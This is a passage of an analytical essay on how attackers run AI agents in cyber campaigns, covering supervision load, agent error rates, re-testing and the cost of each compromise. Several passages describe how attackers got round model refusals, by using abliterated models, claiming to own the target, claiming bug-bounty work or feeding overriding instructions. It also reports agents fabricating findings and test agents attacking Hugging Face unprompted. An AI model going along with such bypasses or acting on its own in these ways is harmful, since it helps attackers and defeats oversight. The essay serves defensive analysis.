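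This kind of work can grow faster than the number of agents. Twelve agents form 66 pairs that might have something to exchange, though most probably never did, since an agent that maintains a server has little use for a list of university websites. Each new agent still gave the operator another set of results to read and possibly pass on. ARTEX avoids much of this copying by having its agents write to a shared graph.

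He did automate other parts of the supervision. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), which summarises a broader Acronis report, explains that he could assign tasks and monitor the agents through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. Reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. The agents could also choose and run several tools without approval prompts, within the permissions they had.

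The operator also told the agents not to bother him, so they decided for themselves which targets were out of scope. They skipped some potentially valuable ones, including a Honduran military base. If they had asked, he could have corrected them in seconds. An approval gate slows agents down, but it gives the operator a chance to notice that they have misunderstood what he wants.

The agents could keep working without him, but when they reported back, they often produced more information than he could handle, and some of it was wrong. This resembles the loss of overview that Cummings and Mitchell found in drone operators.

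He had to do so much himself partly because of his models. Commercial models helped him build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit weaknesses, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused hacking instructions. He therefore ran the attacks almost entirely on "abliterated" models, whose safety training had been removed, on hardware he controlled. Acronis found that these models were less effective and lacked computing power. Someone with stronger models and a framework that shared results automatically might have needed to do much less.

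The agents collected data or gained access at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. They took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei and about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand, they selected 489 possible targets across 45 universities and took data from three of the universities. The Hacker News notes that Acronis' summary describes the theft of medical data in Taipei, while the company's detailed account of the patient platform describes the records only as exposed.

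BOSSAI therefore shows that one person can direct attacks on hundreds of organisations, but not that he supervised hundreds at once. His fan-out wasn't twelve either, because some of the agents only maintained the system and they may not all have been busy at the same time. A fan-out of twelve would require each agent to take up no more than about 8% of his time, including the copying.

### Campaigns that ran on brief instructions

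Other operators did much less between the start of an attack and its result. The hacker in Fagerland's Cairn case, for example, gave the agents a brief of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, while Vapor Panda's operator stepped in to supply old stolen files that the agents could use. Anthropic writes of "dozens of victims handled in parallel by individual operators" in its September 2026 cases, but it doesn't say how many victims any of them was attacking at one time. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that one operator attacked dozens at once.

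The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government used a similar number of agents to BOSSAI. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that as many as eight agents ran in parallel over four days and mapped 21 government systems. The framework ranked possible ways in and updated the ranking as results arrived. When a technique failed, it assigned another agent to research an alternative. In BOSSAI, the operator had to carry results from one agent to the next himself.

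People still did the setup for the attack on Taiwan, which reportedly included persuading the model that it was taking part in an authorised test, as Surace told SC Media. Most of that work came before the agents started. The 21 systems were connected parts of one government, so the case is better evidence of how someone can supervise many tasks within one target than many unrelated targets.

With instructions this brief, the formula can produce very large numbers. An operator who takes three minutes to start a ten-hour run has a fan-out of 201 if he counts only the starting time. Reading the results of 200 runs at five minutes each would take him almost 17 hours, and counting those five minutes per run lowers his fan-out to 76. He could read only the reports of success, which would save a lot of time if most attacks fail, but he would then depend on the agents to recognise success correctly.

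In a July 2026 incident, no operator directed the attack at all. OpenAI agents undergoing a test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware mentions the attack as an example of new models launching unexpected cyberattacks during internal testing. Agents can apparently start an attack that nobody asked for, but the incident doesn't show how much supervision criminals need. A criminal wants particular results, so he still has to choose victims, check what the agents collect and turn it into money. If his agents attacked something he hadn't chosen, he would have a supervision problem even if the attack worked.

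## How often do the agents get things wrong, and what does that cost across many targets?

No public report appears to give a measured error rate for AI agents in a real campaign. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings" in GTG-1002's attacks of September 2025, but gave no number. In its November 2026 account of BOSSAI, Acronis still called the failure rate of agents "severely underreported".

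The share of targets that a campaign compromises does not show how often its agents make mistakes. GTG-1002 got into only a handful of about 30 organisations, but some of the others may have been secure, and an agent that reports no way into a secure network has made no mistake. To measure errors, someone would have to compare the agents' claims with the weaknesses each target actually had.

Most commands from the Aur0ra gang's agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed on the first attempt. These failures may not have slowed the gang much, because an agent can often read the error message and correct the command within seconds. In the attack on Taiwan's government, 84 of 85 stolen accounts gave access to internal systems, according to SecureWorld. But that figure covers only one step of one attack, and the agents had already cracked the passwords.

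The kind of error an agent makes also matters. A false finding wastes the operator's time, while a missed weakness means he loses a potential victim without knowing it. Actions can also fail, models can refuse to help, and a security mistake can expose the whole campaign to investigators.

### False findings

In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, presented public information as critical discoveries, and occasionally made up data. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check every result carefully, and called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Anthropic didn't name the version of Claude. It thought other leading models probably behaved similarly, although it could see only its own.

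Anthropic did not repeat the warning when it described the cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026, in which attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Newer models may fabricate less, or attackers may have become better at catching fabrications. Anthropic may instead have felt it had already made the point.

The attackers in those cases often checked their results. GTG-50020's workflow re-tested its agents' findings, and GTG-50029 had sub-agents whose job included vetting findings from different AI models. GTG-10007 told its agents to require evidence when they hunted for software flaws. The ShinyHunters affiliates tested stolen keys in batches before using or selling them. Some of this checking would make sense even if the agents never invented anything, since stolen passwords expire and human hackers test them too. The checking is therefore only weak evidence that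 agents were still fabricating results.

Reports on other models describe false findings more directly. The framework that attacked Taiwan in July 2026 discarded seven, including a suspected database flaw that turned out to be a mail server timing out. Tom's Hardware notes that researchers couldn't identify the model behind the framework. The count can't give an error rate, because it excludes false findings the framework missed and nobody has published the total number of findings.

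In the BOSSAI case, which Acronis reported in November 2026, the agents still hallucinated and made other mistakes that complicated the operator's work. He was using models well below the best available, and Acronis writes that weaker models are especially prone to hallucination when they handle large quantities of data.

An operator also has to know enough to notice that something is wrong. *Keep going bro you've got this* draws on prompt logs that Cisco Talos' security researchers recovered from criminals and other users of AI tools. One man ran a bulk-mail operation on software that an AI had built and maintained for him. When a report listed all 2,050 sent messages as delivered, he found this implausible and made the AI investigate. He was a weak programmer but an experienced mail operator. The ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the networks their agents were working in,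 so they would have had more trouble recognising an implausibly good result.

### Failed attacks and missed weaknesses

The FortiGate actor, who got into more than 600 firewalls in January and February 2026, kept notes on his failures. Owners had patched the software he was attacking or closed the ports he needed, or their version of the operating system didn't have the flaw. He finally concluded that one confirmed victim's most important systems were "well-protected". AWS found that he largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and moved on to easier targets when he met good defences.

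These failures are better evidence of the man's limits than of his models' limits. He used at least two commercial models, which AWS doesn't name. The AI gave him technically accurate sequences of commands, but he couldn't work out why an attack had failed or adapt when a network differed from the plan. The AI's code had limits too, since the tool it wrote for exploring victims' networks worked in ordinary cases but broke in unusual ones.

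A case from May 2026 is better evidence about agents, because the agent chose the attacks. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session in which a Chinese-speaking attacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes, the open-source agent framework that also appears in the Taiwan and card-theft cases. After the first instruction, the agent seems to have continued without him:

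1. It found 84 installations of a program for building AI applications. One ran a vulnerable version, but the attack also required a setting that this installation didn't have.
2. It compared ten families of products and chose a popular automation program, partly because many GitHub users had bookmarked an exploit for it.
3. It found three installations with vulnerable versions, and then noticed that the exploit needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. The forms it had found all required a login.
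4. It scanned more than 50 further installations, and none had a suitable form.

The agent had made much the same mistake twice, assuming that a vulnerable version was enough for an attack to succeed. Unit 42 considers that the agent failed narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. That seems generous, given that the agent looked at more than 50 installations without finding one with such settings. The attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. But he used different flaws for those attacks, so the results don't show that he was better than his agent at the same job.

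Missed weaknesses are much harder to study, because the log of an attack doesn't record what the agent overlooked. The agent in Unit 42's case had identified 25,209 Chinese installations of the automation program. It sampled about 100 and contacted roughly 40, most of which didn't respond. Unit 42 thinks the agent was probably limiting its search to save computing power. Some of the other 25,000 installations may have been vulnerable, but finding out how many would require a second search.

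There is little evidence from the autumn frameworks. Help Net Security reports that Vapor Panda's ARTEX agents, which ran mostly on DeepSeek in October 2026, switched to another route when one failed, but news accounts of that campaign and of Kaspersky's CyberStrikeAI case don't count the failures. In Gambit's card-theft case, some of the agents' claimed compromises remain unverified, and a clean-up routine deleted 180 of a retailer's database tables. That hurts a thief who wants to copy card details unnoticed, because the shop's owner will soon notice the missing data.

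Talos found that the AI in the bulk-mail case spent a substantial share of its sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

### Refusals and weaker substitutes

A refusal is another way for the agents to fail the attacker, even if the developer doesn't consider it a mistake. It can also lead to more errors later. The BOSSAI operator ended up using less effective local models because commercial ones refused. Acronis doesn't know what the commercial models would have done if he had forged a contract to make the work look legal.

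Other attackers got past refusals with much less effort. In the logs that Talos studied, they often only had to claim that they owned the target or that the work was part of a bug-bounty programme. One model argued with a criminal who was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic version. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after refusals and quickly got what he wanted, so a substitute isn't always much worse. These logs may overstate how easily refusals can be bypassed, because people who gave up after a refusal would have left fewer traces.

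Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* describes a more extreme case from autumn 2026. The non-profit Malbear Labs found an agent running on a DeepSeek Flash model that had attacked a European telecom company and 13 affiliated firms. The operator had given the agent a very long set of instructions to override its safety training, and it did not refuse any request in more than 70 sessions over more than two weeks.

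Refusals therefore seem to hinder some attackers considerably and others hardly at all. They matter most when the permissive models are clearly weaker than the ones that refuse. In Unit 42's case, OpenAI confirmed that its models had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker. He used DeepSeek for his autonomous attacks instead, and they all failed, though a stronger model might also have failed against those targets.

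### Mistakes that expose the campaign

Many attackers left their servers open to investigators. The FortiGate actor stored attack plans, stolen credentials and victims' data without encryption. The BOSSAI operator's misconfigured server held about nine gigabytes of logs, according to Cybernews.

In Unit 42's case, the attacker sent the agent an instruction through the messaging app Telegram, and the agent started a file server in his home directory instead of a separate folder. This exposed his keys, target lists, exploit programs and session logs. He had been fairly careful in other respects, emptying some of his working folders and turning off the storage of some conversations, but an agent with broad permissions can undo such precautions with one badly chosen action.

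Leaving a server open does more harm to an operator who has more targets. If the operator keeps a separate server for each victim, an open one exposes a single intrusion. Operators with many agents tend to keep everything in one place so that the agents can use it, and an investigator who finds that place can warn all the victims.

### What false findings cost across 1,000 targets

Suppose an operator sends his agents to 1,000 organisations, and 5% of them, or 50, have a weakness the agents could exploit. The agents find 80% of those weaknesses and report a false finding at 10% of the other 950 organisations. The operator receives 40 true findings and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the 135 are real, even though the agents were right about 90% of the secure organisations. If he spends ten minutes checking each finding, he needs 22.5 hours.

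The false findings outnumber the true ones because there are 19 secure organisations for every vulnerable one. In general:

**Share of findings that are real = (v × d) ÷ (v × d + (1 − v) × f)**

Here v is the share of organisations that are vulnerable, d is the share of those that the agents detect, and f is the share of the secure organisations where they report a false finding. The result depends heavily on v, even if the agents are equally good throughout:

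| Vulnerable organisations | True findings | False findings | Share real | Total checking time | Checking time per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 17.8 hours | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 22.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 hours | 15 minutes |

All these rates are invented, but they show why an operator gains from choosing neglected targets. Each true finding takes about nine times as much checking when 1% of the organisations are vulnerable as when 20% are. More agents would not help, because they would produce more findings for the same person to read.

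The operator spent no time checking the ten weaknesses that the agents missed. A criminal with 40 other ways in may not care about them, but a spy who needs access to one particular ministry would care a great deal if one of the ten was in that ministry's systems.

The operator could also skip the checking and let the agents attack all 135 organisations. He would save almost three working days, but 95 of the attacks would fail and might set off alarms. That is probably worthwhile if he will take any victim he can get, but not if he needs to stay hidden.

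### Automatic re-testing

Software can do much of the checking. GTG-50020's workflow tested whether each reported entry point gave working access, and GTG-1002's framework used callbacks. In a callback test, the attacker tries to make the target's system contact a server he controls. If the contact arrives, the weakness is probably real.

Suppose the operator with 1,000 targets adds a re-test that passes 95% of true findings and rejects 80% of false ones. He now receives 38 true findings and 19 false ones, so two-thirds are real, and checking them takes 9.5 hours instead of 22.5. The re-test also rejects two real weaknesses, which can happen when a server is briefly offline, but in a mass campaign losing them matters less than saving 13 hours.

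The saving depends on whether the re-test produces new evidence. An agent that confirms its conclusion by rereading its own notes may repeat the mistake, whereas a login attempt or a callback provides evidence from outside the model. By contrast, the agent that Malbear Labs found treated the campaign as a game. It awarded itself points for each system it entered and had reached 3,725 when the researchers discovered it. Unless something else confirmed the break-ins, that score would count only the break-ins the agent reported.

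GTG-1002 used callback tests, but Anthropic still concluded that all of the campaign's results needed careful validation. The tests presumably covered only some of the agents' claims.

### Claims that a machine can't easily test

A program can find out in seconds whether a password works. It is much harder to write a program that can tell whether a document is valuable:

| Claim | Possible automatic test | What the test can miss |
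|---|---|---|
| This password works | Try to sign in | The account may open nothing useful |
| This weakness is real | Wait for a callback | Other software may have made the contact |
| This document is secret | Search for public copies | It may be public somewhere the search doesn't reach |
| This document is valuable | None that is simple | Its value depends on what the operator wants |

GTG-1002's agents made two kinds of false claim. Claude reported credentials that didn't work, which a login attempt would have revealed. It also presented public information as a critical discovery. That mistake was harder to catch because the information itself may have been accurate, and an intelligence officer would have had to judge its importance.

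Re-testing should therefore save operators more time during break-ins than when they sort through stolen data. A card thief can at least check whether a card has expired, but a spy who has stolen a ministry's mailboxes has to read some of the mail or trust an agent's summary of it.

Even a successful test can be misleading, because a defender can set up a decoy system, like those where Amazon recorded ARTEX agents, to accept a stolen password. An automatic re-test would then mark the password as good.

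### When many agents make the same mistake

In the example of 1,000 targets, each mistake is independent of the others. In practice, agents that share a model, a memory or a method can fail at many targets for the same reason, which statisticians call correlated error.

In Unit 42's case, more than 50 attempts with the same exploit failed because none of the targets had the kind of form it needed. Fifty agents using that exploit would have done no better than one. GTG-50020 took a similar risk when it repeated one successful method against thirty AI companies. If all thirty had fixed the weakness, every attack would have failed.

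Shared memory can spread an error in much the same way. If an agent in the insurance broker's network wrongly recorded that a password belonged to an administrator, every other agent that read the record might waste time on it. The BOSSAI operator reused instructions across campaigns, so a wrong entry could have carried over into later campaigns. There is no report that this happened.

Agents that check a finding may miss the same errors as the agent that made it if they all use the same model. In the attack on Taiwan, separate agents rechecked findings, according to SecurityBrief Asia, and SecureWorld reports that a finding had to survive six rounds of verification. The value of six rounds depends on how independent they are. If each round independently rejected 80% of the false findings it received, fewer than one of the 95 in the example would remain after six. If every round missed the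 same 20%, 19 would remain, the same as after one round. Independent rounds would also reject more of the real weaknesses. If each round passed 95% of them, about 29 of the original 40 would remain.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the agents that checked findings in the Taiwan case used the same model as the agents that produced them. GTG-50029's practice of vetting findings from different models should reduce the risk that a checker repeats the original mistake, but perhaps not eliminate it, since models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

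Correlated false findings can take less time to deal with than separate ones if the operator notices the pattern. If all 95 come from one bad rule, such as treating an old version number as proof of a weakness, he might spot it after checking five or six and discard the rest together. That would take him about an hour instead of nearly 16. Correlated misses leave no such pattern for him to notice. If the agents' method can't detect the weakness that most of his targets share, he receives a short list of findings and may conclude that the targets are secure.

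## How much do attackers gain from running agents in parallel?

An operator can tolerate many false findings if each extra target costs only a few dollars, as it did in some of the reported campaigns. But reports tend to describe the attackers' gains with words like "scale" and "speed", which can refer to four different things, only one of which comes from attacking several targets at once.

### Four gains that reports often merge

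Agents could help the operator with 200 firms on his list in any of these ways:

| Gain | What would measure it |
|---|---|
| More targets at once | Number of attacks in progress at the same moment |
| Faster work on each target | Time from the first contact to entry, or from entry to theft |
| Less skill needed | Whether the operator could have carried out the attack without AI |
| Less labour | Hours of the operator's time per compromise |

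An attacker can work quickly without running agents in parallel, and can also run slow agents in parallel. One agent that needs an hour per firm can attack twenty firms in turn and finish in twenty hours. Twenty agents that each need twenty hours to attack one firm can work at the same time and also finish in twenty hours. A report would list the same victims in both cases, so the list alone doesn't show whether the agents ran in parallel.

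Anthropic's September 2026 report illustrates the attackers' gains with breaches that took two to three hours and individual operators who handled dozens of victims in parallel. The short breaches are evidence of speed but not of parallel operation, because an attacker could have carried them out one at a time.

Speed is also poor evidence that an attacker used agents, because a person with a good stolen password could easily complete a breach in three hours. In 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised system to others, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) also describes a criminal group that tricked people over the phone and in one case went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, with no mention of agents. By contrast,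 the agent in Kaspersky's CyberStrikeAI case spent about five hours mapping the network before it moved anywhere, and successful attacks in Fagerland's Cairn case took almost a day. These times cover different stages, so they don't show that agents are slower.

Agents can also save time before an attack, as in the credential theft Google investigated, where the six hours included building the tools.

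It is hard to judge from an operator's prompts how much skill he needs. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes another campaign that used Cairn. Unit 42 attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to Chinese intelligence collection. The attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal, which seems like something a beginner could do, but they had also modified Cairn and added a package of attack skills that the public version lacks. One task included a supplier's remote-access addresses and shared passwords, which someone must have gathered beforehand.

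eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reads the Aur0ra case in a similar way, as experienced criminals using agents to get rid of slow manual steps. The FortiGate actor is a better example of AI making up for a lack of skill, because he struggled whenever the AI's plan didn't work.

The most common gain is probably saved labour, but nobody has published how many hours an operator spends per compromise. An operator who typed only a short prompt may still have spent weeks on the framework and days reading its results.

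### How many attacks were in progress?

Most reports give the number of targets over a whole campaign, which says little about how many the agents attacked at once. A result called Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little, makes it possible to estimate this:

**Average number in progress = rate of completion × average time each takes**

The average number of attacks in progress equals the number completed per day multiplied by the number of days each one takes. If an attacker completes two attacks a day and each takes five days, ten are in progress on an average day.

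The hacker in Fagerland's case began on 25 September 2026. Reuters published its account on Monday 19 October, with figures up to late in the previous week, according to The Business Times. If the count ended on 16 October, it covered 22 days, or 528 hours. In that time the agents broke into about 100 sites, and each success took about 23 hours:

100 ÷ 528 × 23 = about 4.4 successful attacks in progress on average

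If all 1,200 attempts took that long, the result would be much larger:

1,200 ÷ 528 × 23 = about 52 attacks in progress on average

The larger figure holds only if failed attacks also took 23 hours. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, from Lowyat.NET, gives that as the length of the average attack, as TechRadar does, but Reuters and Báo Gia Lai limit it to successful jobs, which is more specific and so more likely to be right. The length of the failed attacks is therefore unknown, and the total could be almost anything above four:

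| Average length of a failed attack | Average number of attacks in progress |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 |
| 6 hours | 17 |
| 12 hours | 29 |
| 23 hours | 52 |
| 48 hours | 104 |

The job lengths in the table are invented, except for the 23 hours. Failed jobs could well have been shorter than successful ones, because the operator stopped some jobs early. They could also have been longer, because an agent can stop once it gets in but may otherwise keep trying. At least one job ran for more than five days. So 52 is neither the most likely figure nor an upper limit.

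The number of attempts affects the estimate less. Lowyat.NET reports that this hacker's cluster accounted for 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects that NorForge tracked, while Reuters counts more than 1,200 websites. One project may have covered several sites. Using 1,139 attempts lowers the estimate from 52 to about 50.

Little's law can also help check claims of simultaneous attacks. In Unit 42's Cairn case, the attackers ran 25 operations, lasting from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, against at least 19 organisations. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team was responsible, "with simultaneous intrusion attempts against 19 organizations inside two weeks". Even if all 25 operations had taken 50 hours and fallen within the same two weeks, an average of fewer than four would have been running at once. Most were presumably shorter, so the true average was probably lower. The attackers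 could have bunched their operations and briefly run many more, but the reported times don't show that they attacked 19 organisations at once.

Gambit's records of the attacks on online retailers show a similar average of just over three scans at a time. Both campaigns covered far more targets than one person could normally attack by hand in the same period, with only a few attacks running at any moment. The agents' long hours may therefore have mattered as much as their number. A single agent running around the clock works 168 hours a week, about four times a person's working week.

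### Targets, compromises and costs

The table brings together the campaigns with the most complete figures:

| Campaign | Targets | Compromised | Duration | Estimated cost of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | A handful | Not reported | Not reported |
| GTG-50029 | 42 organisations | At least 14 | At least a month | None for a month, because the keys were stolen |
| Vapor Panda | Over 200 organisations | 9 confirmed | 11 days | Not reported |
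| Cairn, online shops | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies | About 22 days | About $5,000 |
| Cairn, Unit 42's case | At least 19 organisations | 10 | About two weeks | Not reported |
| Online retailers, Gambit's case | 105 projects | At least 27 companies | Six days | $12,000 to $18,000 for the whole campaign |

The share of targets compromised may not be a fair way to rank the attackers. It was 53% for the attackers Unit 42 described, 33% for the hacktivist GTG-50029, about 8% for the hacker in Fagerland's case, and less than 5% for Vapor Panda.

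This ranking would be meaningless. Vapor Panda and the attackers Unit 42 investigated both targeted semiconductor companies and defence organisations, yet their rates differ more than tenfold. Much of the difference may come from what the investigators counted. CrowdStrike counted nine organisations where it confirmed activity after entry. Unit 42 counted ten, including any organisation where the attackers gained unauthorised access or extracted data. Those attackers also found an open registration page connected to a defence-policy programme, which exposed about 500 user records.

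The target lists also differ in what they include. In the invented broker campaign, nine compromises are 4.5% of the 200 firms on the operator's list but 13% of the 70 he tried to enter. The hacktivist's 42 targets are those he tracked, whereas the agents tried to enter all 1,200 websites. When attackers make repeated attempts, the success rate also depends on whether organisations or operations are counted. Unit 42's attackers succeeded at ten of 19 organisations but needed 25 operations, so they succeeded at 53% of organisations or in 40% of operations.

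Some of the 1,200 websites counted as targets on 16 October were still under attack and might have been compromised later. Targets also differ in difficulty, since a bank is harder to break into than a small shop, whichever framework the attacker uses.

An attacker may not care much about the rate. The hacker in Fagerland's case had a lower rate than the hacktivist but had over 100 victims, while the hacktivist had at least 14.

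### What does a compromise cost?

Fagerland's two prices, $50 per successful intrusion and $5 per job, are consistent. They come from dividing roughly the same total by the number of successes and by the number of jobs, including jobs the operator ended early, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний*. The price per success includes the cost of about eleven failures.

The price per compromise is much higher in Gambit's case. Dividing its estimate of $12,000 to $18,000 by 27 companies gives $440 to $670 in AI use for each. This is probably too high, because the estimate covers the whole campaign, while the count of 27 companies covers only six days of it. But the agents in that case also did more. They moved from websites to databases, decrypted card numbers and planted skimmers, and they used more expensive models for part of the work. Fagerland's $50 is closer to the price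 of a foothold on a website, and we still don't know what that foothold is worth to the hacker.

A well-defended network could cost even more to attack. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. That would cost $140 at a hypothetical price of ten cents per million tokens, or $1,400 at a dollar per million. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently read, so the real bill could have been lower.

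All these prices leave out the servers, the operator's time and whatever he paid for stolen passwords, but they are still low enough to change which targets are worth attacking. Suppose access to a small shop's website would bring a criminal $500, and one attempt in twelve succeeds. A hacker hired at $30 an hour who spends only two hours on each site would cost $720 per success, so the criminal would lose money. Agents at $5 per attempt would cost $60 per success, leaving the criminal $440 before the other expenses.

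Low prices also make it affordable to keep working on a difficult site. If all 1,200 attempts in Fagerland's case lasted 23 hours, the agents worked for a total of 27,600 hours at about 18 cents an hour. If the failed attempts lasted only six hours, the price was about 56 cents an hour. At these rates, another day of an agent's time might cost between $4 and $13. An attacker paying a person by the hour would have strong reasons to give up on a difficult site after a morning's work.

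### Large campaigns without agents

Attackers could reach hundreds or thousands of organisations before they had agents. In 2023 the criminal group Clop exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and affected more than 2,000 organisations, including many whose data was held by a supplier. Clop needed a good exploit and a way to repeat it, and the file servers were similar enough for the same attack to work on each.

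Password spraying is even simpler. The attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no account gets enough attempts to lock. eWeek reports that Murky Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China, did this to more than 340 organisations, mostly in the United States. The report doesn't mention any use of agents. Murky Panda targeted more organisations than Vapor Panda, though the number it got into is unknown. Vapor Panda also used password spraying to reach some of its targets. CrowdStrike saw it try this on at least 12 organisations, in addition to the nine where CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry.

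Attacks on React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, show how fast ordinary exploitation can be. After the flaw became public in December 2025, CrowdStrike responded to suspicious activity at more than 80 victims in four days, or about 20 a day. By comparison, the agents in Fagerland's Cairn case compromised four or five companies a day.

This comparison is unfair to the agents because an unknown number of groups attacked the React2Shell victims. But it also favors the agents, because CrowdStrike counted only the victims it could see. Some of the React2Shell attacks may also have involved agents. AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* describes an attacker in the "Bissa Scanner" case who used two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, to coordinate attacks on a flaw that may have been React2Shell. Still, CrowdStrike writes that the rush to exploit new flaws began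 before the most capable AI models appeared, although it expects those models to speed it up.

When thousands of organisations share one weakness, a script is hard to beat because it takes almost no extra work to run against another victim and it doesn't hallucinate. But the campaign is largely over once the victims all install the same update, whereas one update doesn't end a campaign that uses different weaknesses at different targets.

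### What did the agents add?

The best evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar targets comes from Amazon. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against universities in East Asia that began on 8 September 2026. The operator gave Cairn a list of internet addresses and told it to get control of the machines. At one university the attack went like this:

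1. The agents spent about 16 hours on a database server that let anyone connect without a password. They tried several ways to take control of the machine, and all of them failed.
2. They used a flaw in a neighbouring program to map part of the internal network, then tried passwords on other services, also without success.
3. They collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. Over more than six hours they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. None worked.
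4. They turned to an open-source application for analysing medical images, found a flaw that nobody had reported before, and were able to write files to the server. This last step took about 11 minutes from the time they began to map the application.

A script could have tried the passwords, but it would not have moved from a failed database attack to staff lists and then to an obscure medical program. A skilled person could have done all this, perhaps faster. The agents' advantage was that nearly a day of failure took very little of the operator's attention.

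Amazon's analysts believe that the operator then used the same flaw to enter a second university that ran the same software. He gave the agents a connection into that network and directed them to attack other machines there. This combines the strengths of agents and scripts, because agents find a weakness through long, varied work at one target and the operator then repeats the attack wherever the same weakness exists. Google may have prevented a larger version of this when it discovered an exploit that a criminal planned to use widely, and which Google believes AI had helped to develop.

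There is less evidence about how much agents add after entry. Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, told NDTV that attackers still get in through easy, reliable weaknesses that have existed for years, but that AI helps them expand the intrusion once they are inside. Some reported cases fit this. In the campaign Unit 42 reported, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union and about 31,000 other contacts. At a semiconductor company, one guessed password led to new administrator accounts and lasting access.

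But work after entry is harder to run at many targets than scanning, because each network has to be compromised first. Vapor Panda had over 200 targets but only nine confirmed compromises where it could use its agents after entry. Clop had thousands of victims and would have had far more stolen material for agents to sort. Agents may therefore be most useful after a scripted mass attack, when an operator has too many victims to handle by hand. The reported campaigns provide little evidence of attackers combining agents with scripted attacks on that scale.

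Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of the attackers' work but not its complexity. The attackers used old published flaws, weak passwords, exposed cloud services and mistakes in how websites checked users' permissions. Unit 42's conclusion seems right for most of the campaigns, though Amazon's university case and the control panel whose subtle flaw impressed Fagerland are exceptions. The increase in coverage may matter more than the increase in volume, because a skilled attacker could always have tried every forgotten system at a company but would rarely have found it worth the time.

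Comparing one group before and after it adopted agents would show their effect better than comparing different groups. Vapor Panda is the closest to such a case. According to Help Net Security, CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before October 2026, and observed that its list of targets then grew. But the article doesn't give the earlier number of targets, and the group may also have received new orders or more staff at the same time.

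### What limits the returns?

The supply of weak targets limits what an operator gains from extra agents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms have a weakness the agents can exploit. Twice as many agents may find those 50 in half the time, but they won't find any more. To get more, the operator needs a longer list of firms, better agents or a new flaw to exploit. Other attackers with the same free framework may also be working through the same firms.

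An attacker can sometimes buy better agents. The attackers Unit 42 described ran eight operations on a cheap DeepSeek model and four on a stronger version, which they appear to have kept for second attempts at targets the first attempt had failed to compromise. This is a sensible way to spend money because the cheap model handles the easy targets first, after which each further compromise costs more than the last.

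The time it takes to exploit stolen data also limits the gain. Suppose an extortionist used to spend 40 hours breaking into each victim and ten hours reading the files, writing the demand and negotiating. If agents took over the entire break-in, he could handle five times as many victims but no more, however many agents he ran, because each victim would still take ten hours of his time. He could give agents some of that work too, as GTG-2002 did when it had Claude analyse victims' finances and write the ransom notes, but somebody still has to negotiate and collect the money.

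The limit depends on what the attacker steals. Card records are similar enough to sell in bulk. In Gambit's case, the AI cost only two or three cents per record for 600,000 records, which leaves a good margin even at a low price. A ministry's letters have to be read by someone who knows what the spying government wants to find out. Agents can narrow down which letters need reading, but an intelligence service that steals ten times as many mailboxes won't have ten times as many experts to read them.

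Heavy activity also makes attacks easier to notice. In Amazon's case, the university received more than 30,000 password attempts in about six hours, or roughly 5,000 an hour. Kaspersky found that agents' actions on victims' machines were familiar ones that defenders can already detect. An operator who attacks 200 firms may not mind if 20 of them detect the attack, provided the other 180 don't hear about it.

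Using one server against several targets is risky for the operator if the targets learn about it. Unit 42 published the address of the Hong Kong server that ran the attackers' copy of Cairn, so any organisation could block that address or search its own records for it. Using a separate server for each target would reduce this risk, but the operator would have more servers to set up, pay for and keep secure.

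An exposed controller can have worse consequences. The Cairn panels that NorForge found appeared to let any visitor stop attacks, redirect agents to other targets or restart old projects, according to Lowyat.NET, though NorForge's researchers did not test whether those controls worked without permission. The main hacker had 14 panels. If about 50 attacks were in progress, each panel would have managed three or four on average, so losing one would have disrupted only a few attacks. But he left all 14 visible to NorForge, so spreading the work across them didn't protect the campaign from that mistake.

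A developer can also end many attacks by banning one account. Anthropic banned accounts in all its reported cases, though by then the attackers had often taken what they wanted. Bans are less effective against attackers who have other ways to run models, such as GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, which had stolen keys, and the BOSSAI operator, who had local models.

### Have the economics changed?

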